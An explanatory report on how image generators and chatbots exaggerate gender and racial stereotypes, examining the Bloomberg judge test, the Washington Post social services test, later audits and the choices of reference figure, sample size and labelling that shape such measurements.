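# How AI models exaggerate social stereotypes: gender in portrayals of judges, race in portrayals of food stamp recipients

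## What it means for a model to amplify a social bias

Generative AI models produce text or pictures from a written prompt. When a prompt mentions a kind of person without giving sex or race, such as "a judge" or "a nurse", the output often specifies them anyway. A model amplifies a social bias when its outputs, taken together, are skewed in the same direction as some reference figure, such as the real share of women in a job, but more strongly. For example, a model amplifies a bias if women are a minority in a profession but almost absent from the model's portrayals of it.

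The two best-known examples, both from 2023, come from image generators. Bloomberg's *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse* (2023) found that about 3% of the pictures of judges it made with Stable Diffusion showed women, while 34% of real US judges are women. The example about food stamp recipients comes from a Washington Post test of a later version, Stable Diffusion XL. The prompt, which PetaPixel's *Which AI Image Generator is The Most Biased?* (2023) reproduces, asked for "a person at social services" and did not mention food stamps. None of the people in the pictures was White. Neither test involved a chatbot, though both results are often repeated as facts about chatbots. Chatbots need separate evidence because they learn from different material and then go through further training that can push a skew the other way.

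### How the two kinds of model produce output

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the text so far. *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), gives the example of a model that assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after the words "so long and thanks for". The program draws one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Raising a setting called temperature makes the probabilities more even, and lowering it concentrates them on the most likely word.

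The probabilities come from pretraining, in which developers have a neural network predict each next word in an enormous amount of text, most of it from the web. They adjust the network's internal numbers to make the correct word more likely. The model learns facts and grammar this way, as well as habits of description. Jurafsky and Martin's list of things a network can learn includes the example "The professor said that he". If the text contains enough sentences like it, the model may link professors only with male pronouns. Suppose a model gives "he" a probability of 0.8 and "she" 0.2 at that point. About eighty of every hundred continuations will then have a male professor, but the skew will be visible only when the continuations are counted, because no single one will look odd.

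Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and is not much use as an assistant. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, an early base model wrote a similar request about the theory of gravity. Post-training turns the base model into a chatbot. Developers first train it on example answers to instructions, then on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one as better, and then on tasks such as math problems, where a program can check the answer and reward a correct one.

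*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole training sequence for an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and two shorter stages on selected material completed the base model. For a version with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), these three stages took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine.

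Post-training can substantially change how much social bias a model shows. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini "What is 44:4" under two user names, before and after the reinforcement learning stage of post-training. Before that stage, the answer for "Melissa" was about a ratio of adults to infants, while the one for "Anthony" was about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. Afterwards, the model told both users that 44 divided by 4 is 11. The researchers note that one pair of answers proves nothing, but across four models and a range of tasks they found name-linked biases roughly 3 to 12 times smaller after reinforcement learning than before. A result for a base model therefore may not hold for the chatbot that developers build on it.

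An image generator learns from captioned pictures. Stable Diffusion's training data comes from LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion images and captions that a program gathered from the web without anyone choosing them by hand. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) examines versions trained on the 2.3 billion pairs with English captions. During training, developers add random noise to a picture, and the network learns to remove it using the caption as a guide. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt. Different starting noise gives a different picture, so researchers can generate as many pictures from one prompt as they want to count.

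Most studies of portrayal rely on this kind of counting, called an output audit. For Stanford HAI's *Demographic Stereotypes* (2023), researchers generated 100 images for each description they added to the prompt "a photo of the face of". Seshadri and colleagues generated 500 for each combination of occupation and prompt.

Gender is harder to count in text than in pictures. A portrait of a judge shows a face, which a viewer will usually read as a man's or a woman's, whereas a story can say "the judge" throughout. When Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) audited a language model's descriptions of workers in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, they excluded every text that had no gendered words or had words for both sexes. Their percentages describe only the remaining texts, so a figure of 20% women in text is not quite comparable to a figure of 20% women in pictures, even setting aside differences between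 the models that produced them.

### The world, the training data and the output

Judging whether a model amplifies a social bias involves three proportions: for example, the share of women among people who do a job (the base rate), their share in the text or pictures the model learned from, and their share in what the model produces. The training data can differ from the base rate because the web doesn't represent people in proportion to their numbers. Thaler and colleagues compared all three proportions for 220 occupations, using the open model OLMo 7B and its published training text. Women were scarcer in the training text than in US labour statistics, and only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. Women's share was lower still in the base model's output, but the fully post-trained version over-represented women in most occupations.

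Suppose there is an occupation called lamp inspector, 30% of the world's lamp inspectors are women, and someone asks a model for 100 pictures of one. The gap is the percentage of pictured inspectors who are women minus the reference figure of 30%, in percentage points.

| Women in 100 pictures | Gap from the real share | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 − 30 = 0 | Reflection: the output matches the world |
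| 10 | 10 − 30 = −20 | Amplification: a male-leaning job leans further |
| 42 | 42 − 30 = +12 | Shrinkage: the job still leans male, but less |
| 65 | 65 − 30 = +35 | Reversal: the job now leans female |

If a model portrays 50 of 100 judges as women, the real skew toward men is gone, and above 50 the skew is toward women. A reversed skew isn't amplification, even when it is larger than the real one. For example, 80 women in 100 is further from an even split than the real 30, but the skew is in the opposite direction.

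Amplification can produce a positive or a negative gap, depending on which gender already dominates the job. *AI image generators tend to exaggerate stereotypes*, from Science News Explores, describes an image test in which every flight attendant came out as a woman and every software developer as a man. In the United States, about three in five flight attendants and one in five software developers are women, so the share of women in the images differs from the reference figures by about +40 and −20 percentage points. Both gaps strengthen the stereotype, because the images show more women in a job that is already mostly female and fewer in one that is already mostly male.

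Researchers do not all classify these cases in the same way. For example, *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a study of software that scores the work of English learners, subtracts the disparity between groups in the data from the disparity in the model's predictions. A positive result means the model amplified the disparity, a result near zero means it preserved the disparity, and a negative result can mean the disparity either shrank or reversed. For portrayals of people, it seems worth distinguishing shrinkage from reversal, because a model that shows somewhat too many female lamp inspectors would strike most viewers very differently from one that shows almost only women in the job.

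### Amplified relative to what

So far the reference figure has been the share of real lamp inspectors who are women, 30%. Suppose that women make up only 15% of the lamp inspectors in the training pictures and 20% of those in the model's output. The model has then amplified the skew relative to the real world, with a gap of 20 − 30 = −10 points, but reduced it relative to the training data, with a gap of 20 − 15 = +5 points. A newspaper could report that the model exaggerates a stereotype while the developer replied that it softens one, and both would have their arithmetic right. Saying that a model "amplified" a bias is therefore meaningless without a reference figure.

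Seshadri and colleagues make the same point about real models, writing that the two comparisons "answer fundamentally different questions". Comparing a model's output with its training data isolates what the model has added, which a developer looking for the fault needs to know. Comparing the output with the world measures the combined effect of the data and the model, so it can show whether a set of pictures misleads people about judges. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) addresses the developer's question, so it measures the skew in the training set and the skew in the output separately, each by the share of images that fit the stereotype (male surgeons, female nurses).

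Sometimes the training data is the only sensible basis for comparison. *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) used CelebA, a collection of face photographs in which about 58% of the people are women. No profession or population has a base rate that this figure ought to match. One version of the model generated close to 58% women. Deeper versions generated a higher share, which is amplification in the strict sense, here in favour of women.

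Whether a model appears to amplify a bias can depend on which training pictures its output is compared with. Seshadri and colleagues found women in 25% of the training pictures of engineers and 10% of the pictures Stable Diffusion generated. But many training captions state the person's sex, while the test prompts did not. Among training pictures whose captions left it out, women made up about 10%, the same as in the output.

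Measuring amplification also requires choosing a real-world figure for comparison. Bloomberg compared its pictures with the US workforce, on the grounds that material from the United States dominates the web. Using another country's judges would have given a different gap. For "a person at social services", even the population to count is unclear, since the phrase could describe a claimant or a caseworker.

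Some researchers instead use an even split as the reference figure, which gives a gap of 20 − 50 = −30 points for the lamp inspectors. Because an even split has no lean to amplify, this gap only measures how far the output is from balance. By this standard, a perfectly accurate portrayal of a male-dominated job counts as biased. Seshadri and colleagues, who define bias this way, remark that merely preserving a skew may be undesirable. A publisher illustrating a children's book about careers might well agree, while one illustrating a report on the current judiciary would want the real share. Researchers cannot settle by measurement which reference figure is right, but they can state which one they use.

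### Skewed portrayal and unequal treatment

A model can also be unfair without portraying anybody, as when a bank's software turns down a loan because of the applicant's race. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) uses the established terms "allocational harms" and "representational harms". Allocational harms arise when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between social groups. Representational harms arise when a system portrays some groups less favourably than others, demeans them or fails to recognise that they exist. The paper classes language that misstates a group's share of the population as a representational harm, so the underrepresentation of female judges belongs in that category.

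Evidence of representational harm is easily mistaken for evidence of allocational harm. Blodgett and colleagues read 146 papers on bias in language technology and found 30 that gave allocational harm as a motive, but only four that proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Researchers often pointed to a stereotype in a model and speculated about how it would affect the screening of job applications, without measuring the effect. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still calls allocational bias "a direct consequence" of representational bias. That may be true in some systems, but counting faces in pictures cannot show that one causes the other.

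Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, also distinguish what a system does from the effects this has in the world. In their account, output stereotypes a group when it treats the members as alike, as different from other people, and as more or less genuine members according to whether they have some trait. Flattering generalisations count as well as insulting ones. Their examples are single sentences, such as "Gay men are not very masculine". The definition fits skewed portrayals awkwardly, because one picture of a male judge doesn't generalise about anyone. If Bloomberg's test shows a stereotype, it is in the full set of 300 pictures, which someone who asks for only one picture will never see.

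Unequal treatment requires a different test. Eloundou and colleagues distinguish fairness to the person using a chatbot from fairness to people whom a system ranks, such as job applicants. They test the first by sending the same request under different names and comparing the answers. A chatbot would fail if it advised Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor. This is a paired test, in which only one detail changes, such as the name, a stated identity or a dialect. A model can pass a paired test and fail an output audit, or the reverse. A chatbot that makes half the judges in its stories women could still give Mary and John different careers advice. An image generator that draws almost no female judges may never receive the user's name, in which case it can't treat users differently by name.

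## Image generators: the judge test, the social services test and later audits

Bloomberg published its audit of Stable Diffusion's output in June 2023. Two reporters, Leonardo Nicoletti and Dina Bass, had the generator make 300 pictures for each of 14 jobs, seven well paid and seven badly paid, and for each of three words connected with crime, for a total of 5,100 pictures. Reporters looked at each picture and recorded whether the person seemed to be a man, a woman or not clearly either. For skin tone, they averaged the colour of the face and placed it on a six-step scale, with three steps counted as lighter skin and three as darker.

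### The judge test

About 3% of the pictures for "judge" showed women, or roughly 9 out of 300. The 95% confidence interval, which accounts for random variation between batches, runs from about 1.6% to 5.6%. A generator that drew women at the real rate of 34% would have produced about 102, give or take 8 or so, so chance can't explain the difference. The interval doesn't account for labelling mistakes or the possibility that a different prompt wording might have changed the mix.

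Other counts also support the 34% figure. The National Association of Women Judges' *2021 US State Court Women Judges* lists 6,056 women among 17,778 state court judges, which is 34%. About 33% of federal judges were women in 2024, according to The Badger Project (2026), a Wisconsin news outlet. Women's share is higher on states' highest courts, at 43% (Harshman, 2025, *FAQ: Women in state courts of last resort*). It is also higher in some states, such as California, where it was 45% at the end of 2025, up from 26% in 2006 (California Courts, *Research and data*).

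| Judges counted | Women | Gap for a generator showing 3% |
|---|---|---|
| US federal judges, 2024 | 33% | −30 points |
| US state court judges, 2021 | 34% | −31 points |
| State courts of last resort, February 2025 | 43% | −40 points |
| California judges, end of 2025 | 45% | −42 points |

The images exaggerate the real shortage of women by at least 30 percentage points, compared with any of these figures. The first two rows are the fair comparison because the prompt didn't specify a state or a level of court.

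Official labour surveys are a less reliable source than court records for counting judges, because so few people hold the job. In FRED's *Employed full time*, a data series from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, the number of women working full time as judges, magistrates and other judicial workers falls from 34,000 in 2023 to 23,000 in 2024, then rises to 30,000 in 2025. The actual number did not drop by a third in one year and mostly recover the next. The survey probably reaches so few judges that its estimates jump around from year to year.

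Bass raised a different caveat in Marketplace's *Is AI more biased than humans?* (2023). Stable Diffusion was trained on pictures from around the world, so comparing its output with American workers is "not a perfect comparison". The pictures still give a false impression of American judges.

Judges were an extreme case of a wider tendency to underrepresent women. Women made up 7% of the pictures of doctors, but 39% of real US doctors. The pictures overrepresented women in only four jobs, all badly paid: cashier, dishwasher, housekeeper and social worker.

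The results on race are harder to interpret because they compare skin colour measured from a picture with a racial category that people choose for themselves. Bloomberg's Leonardo Nicoletti (2023) reported that 70% of the pictures of fast-food workers showed people with darker skin, although 70% of US fast-food workers are White. For "inmate", the generator made five pictures of darker-skinned people for every picture of a lighter-skinned one, although people of colour make up less than half of US prisoners. Many people who call themselves White, including many Hispanic people, could fall in the darker half of a colour scale, and a shadow on the face can put anyone there. Such cases would have to be very common to explain the difference between the 30% of fast-food workers who aren't White and the 70% of pictures showing darker skin, so the direction of the gap is probably right. But its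 size can't be calculated exactly in percentage points, though it can for female judges.

### The social services test

The Washington Post's test, by Nitasha Tiku, Kevin Schaul and Szu Yu Chen, followed in November 2023. It used Stable Diffusion XL, a later and larger version of Stable Diffusion, to generate seven to ten pictures for each prompt. None of the people in the pictures for "a portrait photo of a person at social services" was White. The Post compared this with the recipients of food stamps, the US government's help with grocery bills. In a 2020 Census Bureau survey, 63% of recipients were White and 27% were Black.

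The prompt did not mention food stamps, which the Post chose as its comparison, and another source gives a different figure from the 63%. *Who gets food stamps?* (Tuquero, 2025), a PolitiFact fact-check, gives the Agriculture Department's breakdown for 2023: 35.4% White, 25.7% Black, 15.6% Hispanic, 3.9% Asian, 1.3% Native American and 1% multiracial. The department had no race on record for the remaining 17%.

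Most of the gap between 63% and 35.4% may come from how the two sources classify the same people. Census Bureau surveys ask about Hispanic origin separately from race, so a Hispanic person can also count as White, but the department's breakdown puts Hispanic people in a separate category. The department also includes people of unknown race in the total but in none of the groups. Leaving them out raises the White share to about 43%. If every Hispanic person and every person of unknown race were White, the share would reach 68%, above the Post's 63%. Both figures could therefore fairly describe roughly the same population.

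The two sources also identify food stamp recipients differently. The survey relies on what people report about themselves, whereas the department runs the programme. Colleen Heflin, a food policy researcher at Syracuse University, told Tuquero that answers about food stamps in another Census survey have "a great deal of measurement error" compared with the programme's records. White people are the largest group in both sources, so a set of pictures without any white people looks odd by either measure, though how odd depends on which figure is used.

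If a generator draws a White person with probability *p* in each picture, independently of the others, the chance that *n* pictures contain no White person is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For example, if *p* is 63%, the chance for seven pictures is 0.37⁷, or about 0.0009.

| Share of White people assumed | No White person in 7 pictures | No White person in 10 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 63% (2020 Census survey) | 0.09% | 0.005% |
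| 43% (2023 records, unknown race left out) | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 35.4% (2023 records, as published) | 4.7% | 1.3% |

Even seven pictures are enough to rule out an accurate portrayal if the Post's own figure is the benchmark. The result is much less surprising under the department's published figure, with a probability between one in 79 and one in 21. Reporters who try a couple of dozen prompts and print the most striking results would occasionally see a coincidence of that size.

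Seven or ten pictures are also too few to show how rare White people are in the generator's output for this prompt. If none of ten pictures shows a White person, the true share could still be as high as about 26%, and if none of seven does, about 35%. It is therefore reasonable to conclude from the test that Stable Diffusion XL under-represented White people at social services, but not that AI never shows White people on welfare, which is how people tend to repeat the result.

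The results also differed considerably between image generators. Within days, PetaPixel ran the Post's prompt through two competitors. Midjourney showed only White people, though the reviewer doubted that it had interpreted the prompt correctly, and OpenAI's DALL-E 2 showed a mix of races. PetaPixel published no counts, so these are impressions from a handful of pictures.

### Race in larger samples

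*Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) was the earliest large study of the link between race and low status, and came before both newspaper tests. It tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, which usually drew someone with dark skin when asked for a poor person, while 99% of the software developers it drew had light skin. According to Science News Explores, almost all the pictures still showed dark-skinned people when the researchers asked for a "poor white person". That is stronger evidence of a fixed association than the Post's result, because the prompt stated the race and the generator still got it wrong.

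The largest sample from Stable Diffusion XL, the version the Post used, is in AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki's *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024). They generated 10,000 pictures for each of 32 professions. White people were the most common group in 21 of the 25 professions in the main analysis. Among the seven professions outside that analysis, TV presenters were mostly White, janitors mostly Black and garbage collectors mostly Middle Eastern. The link between low-paid work and darker skin remains in this sample, which is too large for chance to be a serious concern.

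In *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones*, Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan (2025) compared Stable Diffusion XL with two earlier versions. Their prompts covered 93 stigmatised identities, including various disabilities and religious affiliations. Stable Diffusion XL gave people with these identities skin that was 13.5% darker on average than the earlier versions did. It also drew 60% of the identities with a narrower range of skin tones than people without a stigma. The Post's evidence from the same generator is thin, but it is consistent with these findings.

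Racial patterns differ among newer generators. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Imagen 4 Fast, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Black Forest Labs' Flux Schnell. The researchers wrote 150 prompts that named an American place, an occupation or a surname but never a race, and made 100 pictures per prompt with each generator. Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the 45,000 pictures by apparent race. The researchers then compared the results for each prompt with census data for that place, occupation or surname.

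All three generators showed too few Black people. Imagen 4 Fast fell short of the census figure for every prompt where the real Black share was above 5%, and the shortfall was largest for places and surnames where Black people make up more than 40%. Flux Schnell and Imagen 4 Fast showed too many White people, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 showed too few, largely because it showed so many Asian people, including too many Asian chief executives and actors.

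Mucher and colleagues measure the share of pictures that would have to change racial category to match the census. This share averaged 31% for both Flux Schnell and Imagen 4 Fast, and 45% for Stable Diffusion 3.5. Stable Diffusion 3.5 was the least accurate by this measure, but it also had the widest range of skin tones. The measure doesn't distinguish stereotypes from other departures from the US population, so an accidental surplus of Asian actors counts as heavily as a surplus of Black janitors would.

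Apparent race is also hard to label. Two of the researchers sorted 300 of the pictures by hand and agreed with each other only somewhat more than they agreed with Gemini. Agreement was worst for the Hispanic category, which Gemini often chose for people the researchers had called White. The same difficulty applies to the Post's pictures. One viewer might see a light-skinned Hispanic person at social services as White and another might not, just as in the two sets of food stamp figures.

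### Gender across models and jobs

For gender, there is more research after 2023, and it is easier to compare with the judge test. Luccioni and colleagues' *Stable Bias* (2023), one of the first broad audits, covered about 150 occupations in Stable Diffusion and other generators and found mostly men and mostly White people. Srinivasan and colleagues (2024) looked at Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2. In all three, women and Black people made up a smaller share of the workers pictured than in either US labour statistics or Google's image results. These studies established that Bloomberg's finding did not depend on its particular prompts, but the generators they tested are now several years old.

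*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) tested 13 commercial generators in the summer of 2025. Its 75 prompts each described a person at work without hinting at their sex. Of these, 25 were for mostly male professions, 25 for mostly female ones and 25 for professions with no strong association with either sex. Each generator was asked for one picture per prompt. The generators refused ten requests, mostly for figures of authority, and produced 965 pictures. Nine of the refusals came from Amazon's Titan. A language model decided whether each picture showed a man, and a human checker agreed with it on 135 of the 140 pictures checked.

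Men appeared in 93.0% of the pictures for mostly male professions, where they hold an average of 81.1% of US jobs. For professions without a strong gender association, they appeared in 68.3% of the pictures but hold 49.8% of the jobs. Contreras got the workforce figures by having four language models look them up and taking the median answer. The figure for any single job could well be wrong, but averages over 25 jobs should be more reliable.

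Contreras concluded that the generators exaggerate stereotypes in both directions, but his figures support this only for the mostly male professions. In the mostly female ones, men appeared in 22.5% of the pictures and hold 17.0% of the real jobs, so the generators showed slightly too many men. He describes this difference of about 5.6 points as a shortage of men, apparently because he reversed the sign. His range for individual jobs extends to −60 points, but a shortage of men that large is impossible where men hold at most 47% of any job. The 5.6-point difference is also small enough to be due to chance.

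The generators differ widely, which the averages don't show. This table gives the share of women for five of the 13 generators. It counts anyone the scorer did not judge to be a man as a woman.

| Generator | Mostly male jobs | Jobs with no strong association | Mostly female jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| US workforce | 19% | 50% | 83% |
| Runway Gen-4 | 4% | 60% | 96% |
| OpenAI GPT Image 1 | 4% | 12% | 84% |
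| Google Imagen 4 | 4% | 56% | 84% |
| Recraft V3 | 0% | 4% | 76% |
| Amazon Nova Canvas | 36% | 56% | 62.5% |

Runway's Gen-4 had the most exaggerated division of labour of the 13 generators, although its overall share of women, 53%, was one of the most balanced. It showed women in nearly all its pictures of mostly female jobs and almost none of its pictures of mostly male ones. Recraft V3 had the fewest women overall and drew men for almost everything except jobs strongly associated with women. Nova Canvas moved both mostly female and mostly male jobs towards an even split. Each cell is based on about 25 pictures, so one picture changes the result by four percentage points, and small differences between generators mean little. But the difference between Gen-4 and Nova Canvas is far too large to be due to chance, and it shows that a strong skew isn't inevitable in a commercial product.

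### Stable Diffusion's judges since 2023

In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) come closest to rerunning Bloomberg's test. They made 8,000 pictures with four generations of Stable Diffusion (1.5, 2.1, XL and 3 Medium). The prompts covered 20 occupations in five wordings, including "a photo of a" and "a headshot of a", and each model made 20 pictures per prompt. A program called DeepFace labelled each face as a man's or a woman's.

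Men appeared in 76.4% of all the pictures. Their share rose from 77.0% in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 77.3% in 2.1 and 81.0% in XL, then fell to 70.1% in 3 Medium. Gupta and Brown note that XL, the worst of the four, is also among the most widely used, and that its users have no particular reason to know that a later version does better.

"Judge" was one of the 20 occupations, and its reference figure was 34% women. Women were under-represented in nearly every combination of job and version, and Gupta and Brown name only mechanics and pilots as exceptions, so women's share of the judges was below 34% in all four versions. In their totals, Stable Diffusion XL showed women in about 35 of 1,000 pictures across ten mostly male occupations, including judge. Six of the other occupations account for at least 24 of those, so at most about 11 of the 100 pictures of judges showed women. Bloomberg's 3%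 is consistent with that limit. Judges were the least racially varied of the 20 occupations, with 68.8% White across the four versions.

Stable Diffusion 3 Medium did better overall, but nearly all the improvement was in mostly female jobs. Its average gap for women was −20.4 points, compared with −31.2 for XL. For the ten mostly female jobs, the gap shrank from −45.9 to −26.0, so the gap for the ten mostly male jobs must have hardly changed, from about −16.5 to −14.8. Version 1.5 had done slightly better than either on the mostly male jobs, at about −13. The share of men among pilots rose to 98%, from between 80% and 88% in earlier versions. The newer generator may not be much more likely than the older ones to portray a judge as a woman.

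### Too many men in women's jobs

The generator in the judge test exaggerated a real imbalance, but Gupta and Brown's pictures of ten mostly female occupations show what the previous section calls a reversal. Men appeared in 57.6% of the pictures, although women hold about 81% of those jobs on average. Stable Diffusion XL showed women as 31% of hair stylists, where the real share is 92%, and version 2.1 showed women as 17% of teachers, where the real share is 74%.

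| Jobs | Women in the pictures | Women in the US workforce | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly male (Contreras) | 7.0% | 18.9% | −12 points |
| No strong association (Contreras) | 31.7% | 50.2% | −19 points |
| Mostly female (Contreras) | 77.5% | 83.0% | −6 points |
| Mostly male (Gupta and Brown) | 4.8% | 19.8% | −15 points |
| Mostly female (Gupta and Brown) | 42.4% | 80.9% | −39 points |

Every gap in the table is negative, which is what a general surplus of men would produce. Exaggeration would have made the gaps for nurses and hair stylists, the two mostly female jobs, positive. Both would produce a negative gap in a mostly male job, so telling them apart requires the results for nurses and hair stylists as well as judges.

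Some generators do exaggerate. Gen-4 showed women in 96% of the mostly female jobs, and every flight attendant in the early test by Bianchi and colleagues was a woman. Even generators that draw too many men keep much of the real order of jobs by share of men. Contreras found a correlation of 0.87 between the share of men in a profession's pictures and the share of men in that profession in the US workforce, so these generators still drew more men as engineers than as nurses.

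It is uncertain how much image generators overrepresent men in mostly female jobs. Contreras found a surplus of about 6 percentage points, and Gupta and Brown found 39. They tested different generators and different jobs, which could account for much of the gap. But Gupta and Brown and Bloomberg's reporters both tested Stable Diffusion, and their results for social workers can't both be typical of it. Bloomberg's reporters found more women than in the real workforce, whereas between 71% and 80% of the social workers were men in Gupta and Brown's three older versions.

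Part of the answer may be the labelling. Bloomberg's reporters judged the pictures by eye, while Gupta and Brown used DeepFace, a program that learned mainly from real photographs. If DeepFace mistakes generated women for men more often than the reverse, it would inflate the result for mostly female jobs. One of the two researchers checked its labels on 50 pictures and agreed with 48. Since most of the pictures showed men, the sample probably included only a dozen or so labelled as women, which makes it a weak test for errors that run in one direction. This objection doesn't affect the results for programmers and firefighters, who were 94% to 100% men in every version, but a human recount of the hair stylists would be useful.

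Gupta and Brown also tested OpenAI's generator, GPT-image-1, on five jobs, with 20 pictures for each. It drew 80% of programmers as men, compared with at least 97% for the Stable Diffusion versions. But it also drew 35% of nurses as men, when the real share is 13%. The nurse result is weak evidence because it comes from only seven pictures out of 20, though it points in the same direction.

### When the prompt names no job

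The surplus of men does not extend to pictures of people in general. Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026), in *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, left out occupations. They made 1,344 portraits with DALL-E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stable Diffusion XL in March and April 2025. Of these, 576 tested who appears when the prompt asks for a "person", a "warm person" or a "competent person", with 64 per prompt on each platform. The rest came from prompts for a man or a woman and tested how the generators portray each.

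For the plain prompt, 73.4% of the portraits of a "person" showed women, although the researchers had expected men to outnumber women. Adding "warm" to the prompt barely changed this share, but adding "competent" cut it to 23.4%.

| Share of women | "Person" | "Warm person" | "Competent person" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 48.4% | 45.3% | 28.1% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 87.5% | 81.3% | 0% |
| Midjourney 6.1 | 84.4% | 87.5% | 42.2% |

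Stable Diffusion XL produced women in 56 of 64 pictures for the plain prompt, but none when an adjective for competence was added. No base rate can account for this change, since nobody keeps statistics on the sex of competent people, and the reference figure here is an even split. Weinmann and colleagues suggest that the surplus of women for the plain prompt may come from the companies' attempts to correct an earlier surplus of men. If that is right, the correction did not carry over to a prompt that mentions competence. A correction limited in this way could also help explain why a generator that produces women for "person" still produces men for most jobs, though the study did not test either idea.

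The portraits of men and women also differed in pose. Women tilted their heads by 7.7 degrees on average and men by 5.6, and in the two generators that produced smiling people, the women smiled more broadly. The men's faces filled more of the frame in DALL-E 3 and Midjourney, but not in Stable Diffusion XL. An audit that only counts men and women would not detect these differences, because a generator could show exactly 34% of judges as women and still pose them less formally than the men.

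The wording of a prompt also affects how often men appear within the same occupation. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) includes a small test of Midjourney with two pictures for each of 67 occupations, one from a prompt that named the job and one from a prompt that described the work. Men appeared in 82.1% of the pictures when the prompt named the job and in 65.7% when it described the work. The word "surgeon" may therefore produce more pictures of men than a description of what a surgeon does. Gupta and Brown found a similar sensitivity to wording in Stable Diffusion, which increased or stayed level with each redesign they tested. The share of men for a given job typically varied by about 10 points between wordings in version 1.5 and by 13 in version 3 Medium. It varied more for mostly female jobs than for mostly male ones, so a single prompt is a particularly poor guide to how a generator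 portrays nurses or librarians.

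## How amplification is measured

An output audit reduces hundreds or thousands of outputs to a few numbers. The researcher chooses the wording of the prompt, the number of outputs, how to label the people in them, a reference figure and a summary statistic. Any of these choices can determine whether the audit finds amplification.

### Prompts and sample sizes

Prompts that mean the same thing can give different results. In *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) asked Stable Diffusion for the face of "an individual", "a human being", "one person" and "a person", and the balance of men and women differed markedly among the four prompts. Small additions can also change the results when models generate text. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had language models write stories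 about workers. Giving the worker a university degree roughly doubled the odds that the model made the worker a woman.

A prompt can also force the model to specify a gender. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, asked ten language models for the opening of a story about a worker, "including the full name of the main character". This meant the models couldn't write "the plumber" throughout, and a full name nearly always suggests a gender.

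Comparing a base model with a chatbot is harder, because the two need different prompts. The base model did not respond coherently to questions, so Thaler and colleagues gave it unfinished sentences to continue and gave the post-trained versions questions. Some of the difference they found may therefore come from the prompts rather than post-training.

The number of outputs determines how small a gap an audit can detect. If a share *p* comes from *n* independent outputs, its 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a share near 50%, that is about 22 percentage points with 20 outputs, 10 with 100 and 6 with 300. If a generator shows women in 4 of 20 pictures of judges, the generator's true share could be anywhere from about 8% to 42%, which is compatible with the 34% of real judges who are women. If it shows women in 60 of 300, which is also 20%, the range is about 16%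 to 25%, so the generator clearly shows too few women.

As in the social services test, even a result of zero leaves the true rate uncertain. Wang, Brignac and colleagues had language models write profiles of people, often 50 per group, in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025). When a trait appeared in none of the 50 profiles, the 95% confidence interval for its rate still reached 7.13%.

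Small samples can also make a model look more sensitive to wording than it is. Gupta and Brown measured sensitivity as the standard deviation, across five wordings, of the share of pictures showing men. They used 20 pictures per wording and got averages of 10 to 13 points. With 20 independent pictures per wording, chance would give a standard deviation of about 11 points for a job where half the pictures show men, and about 5 points where 95% do. Much of the reported sensitivity could therefore be due to chance, as could much of the difference in sensitivity between mostly female and mostly male jobs. However, Gupta and Brown reused the same starting noise, which may have made the results for different wordings more alike than independent samples would be.

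These margins describe one finished model. Training the same kind of model again can change the result, as Wang and Russakovsky (2021) showed in *Directional Bias Amplification*. They trained image classifiers five times each with different random starting points. Accuracy barely changed between runs, but the fairness measures varied so much that the researchers could not tell which of three designs was fairest. Of 48 recent fairness papers they checked, 25 gave no margin of error for a fairness measure.

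### Labelling the people

Researchers can count the women in stories by checking names, checking pronouns or having another model read the text. Chen and colleagues used names, because a story often has several characters and "she" could refer to any of the women. Their software matched human labels in 98.77% of 3,000 stories. Gadhia and colleagues had a language model read the stories, and tested it on stories whose prompts stated the worker's gender. Counting pronouns would not have worked for 15.9% of those stories, which were in the first person and contained no gendered pronouns.

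| Material | Method | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Stories (Chen and colleagues) | Character's name | 98.77% correct |
| Stories (Gadhia and colleagues) | Language model as reader | 90.5% correct, 5.5% wrong, 4.0% no gender found |
| Generated faces (Teo and colleagues) | Image classifier | About 97% correct |
| Generated pictures (Gupta and Brown) | DeepFace | 48 of 50 correct |

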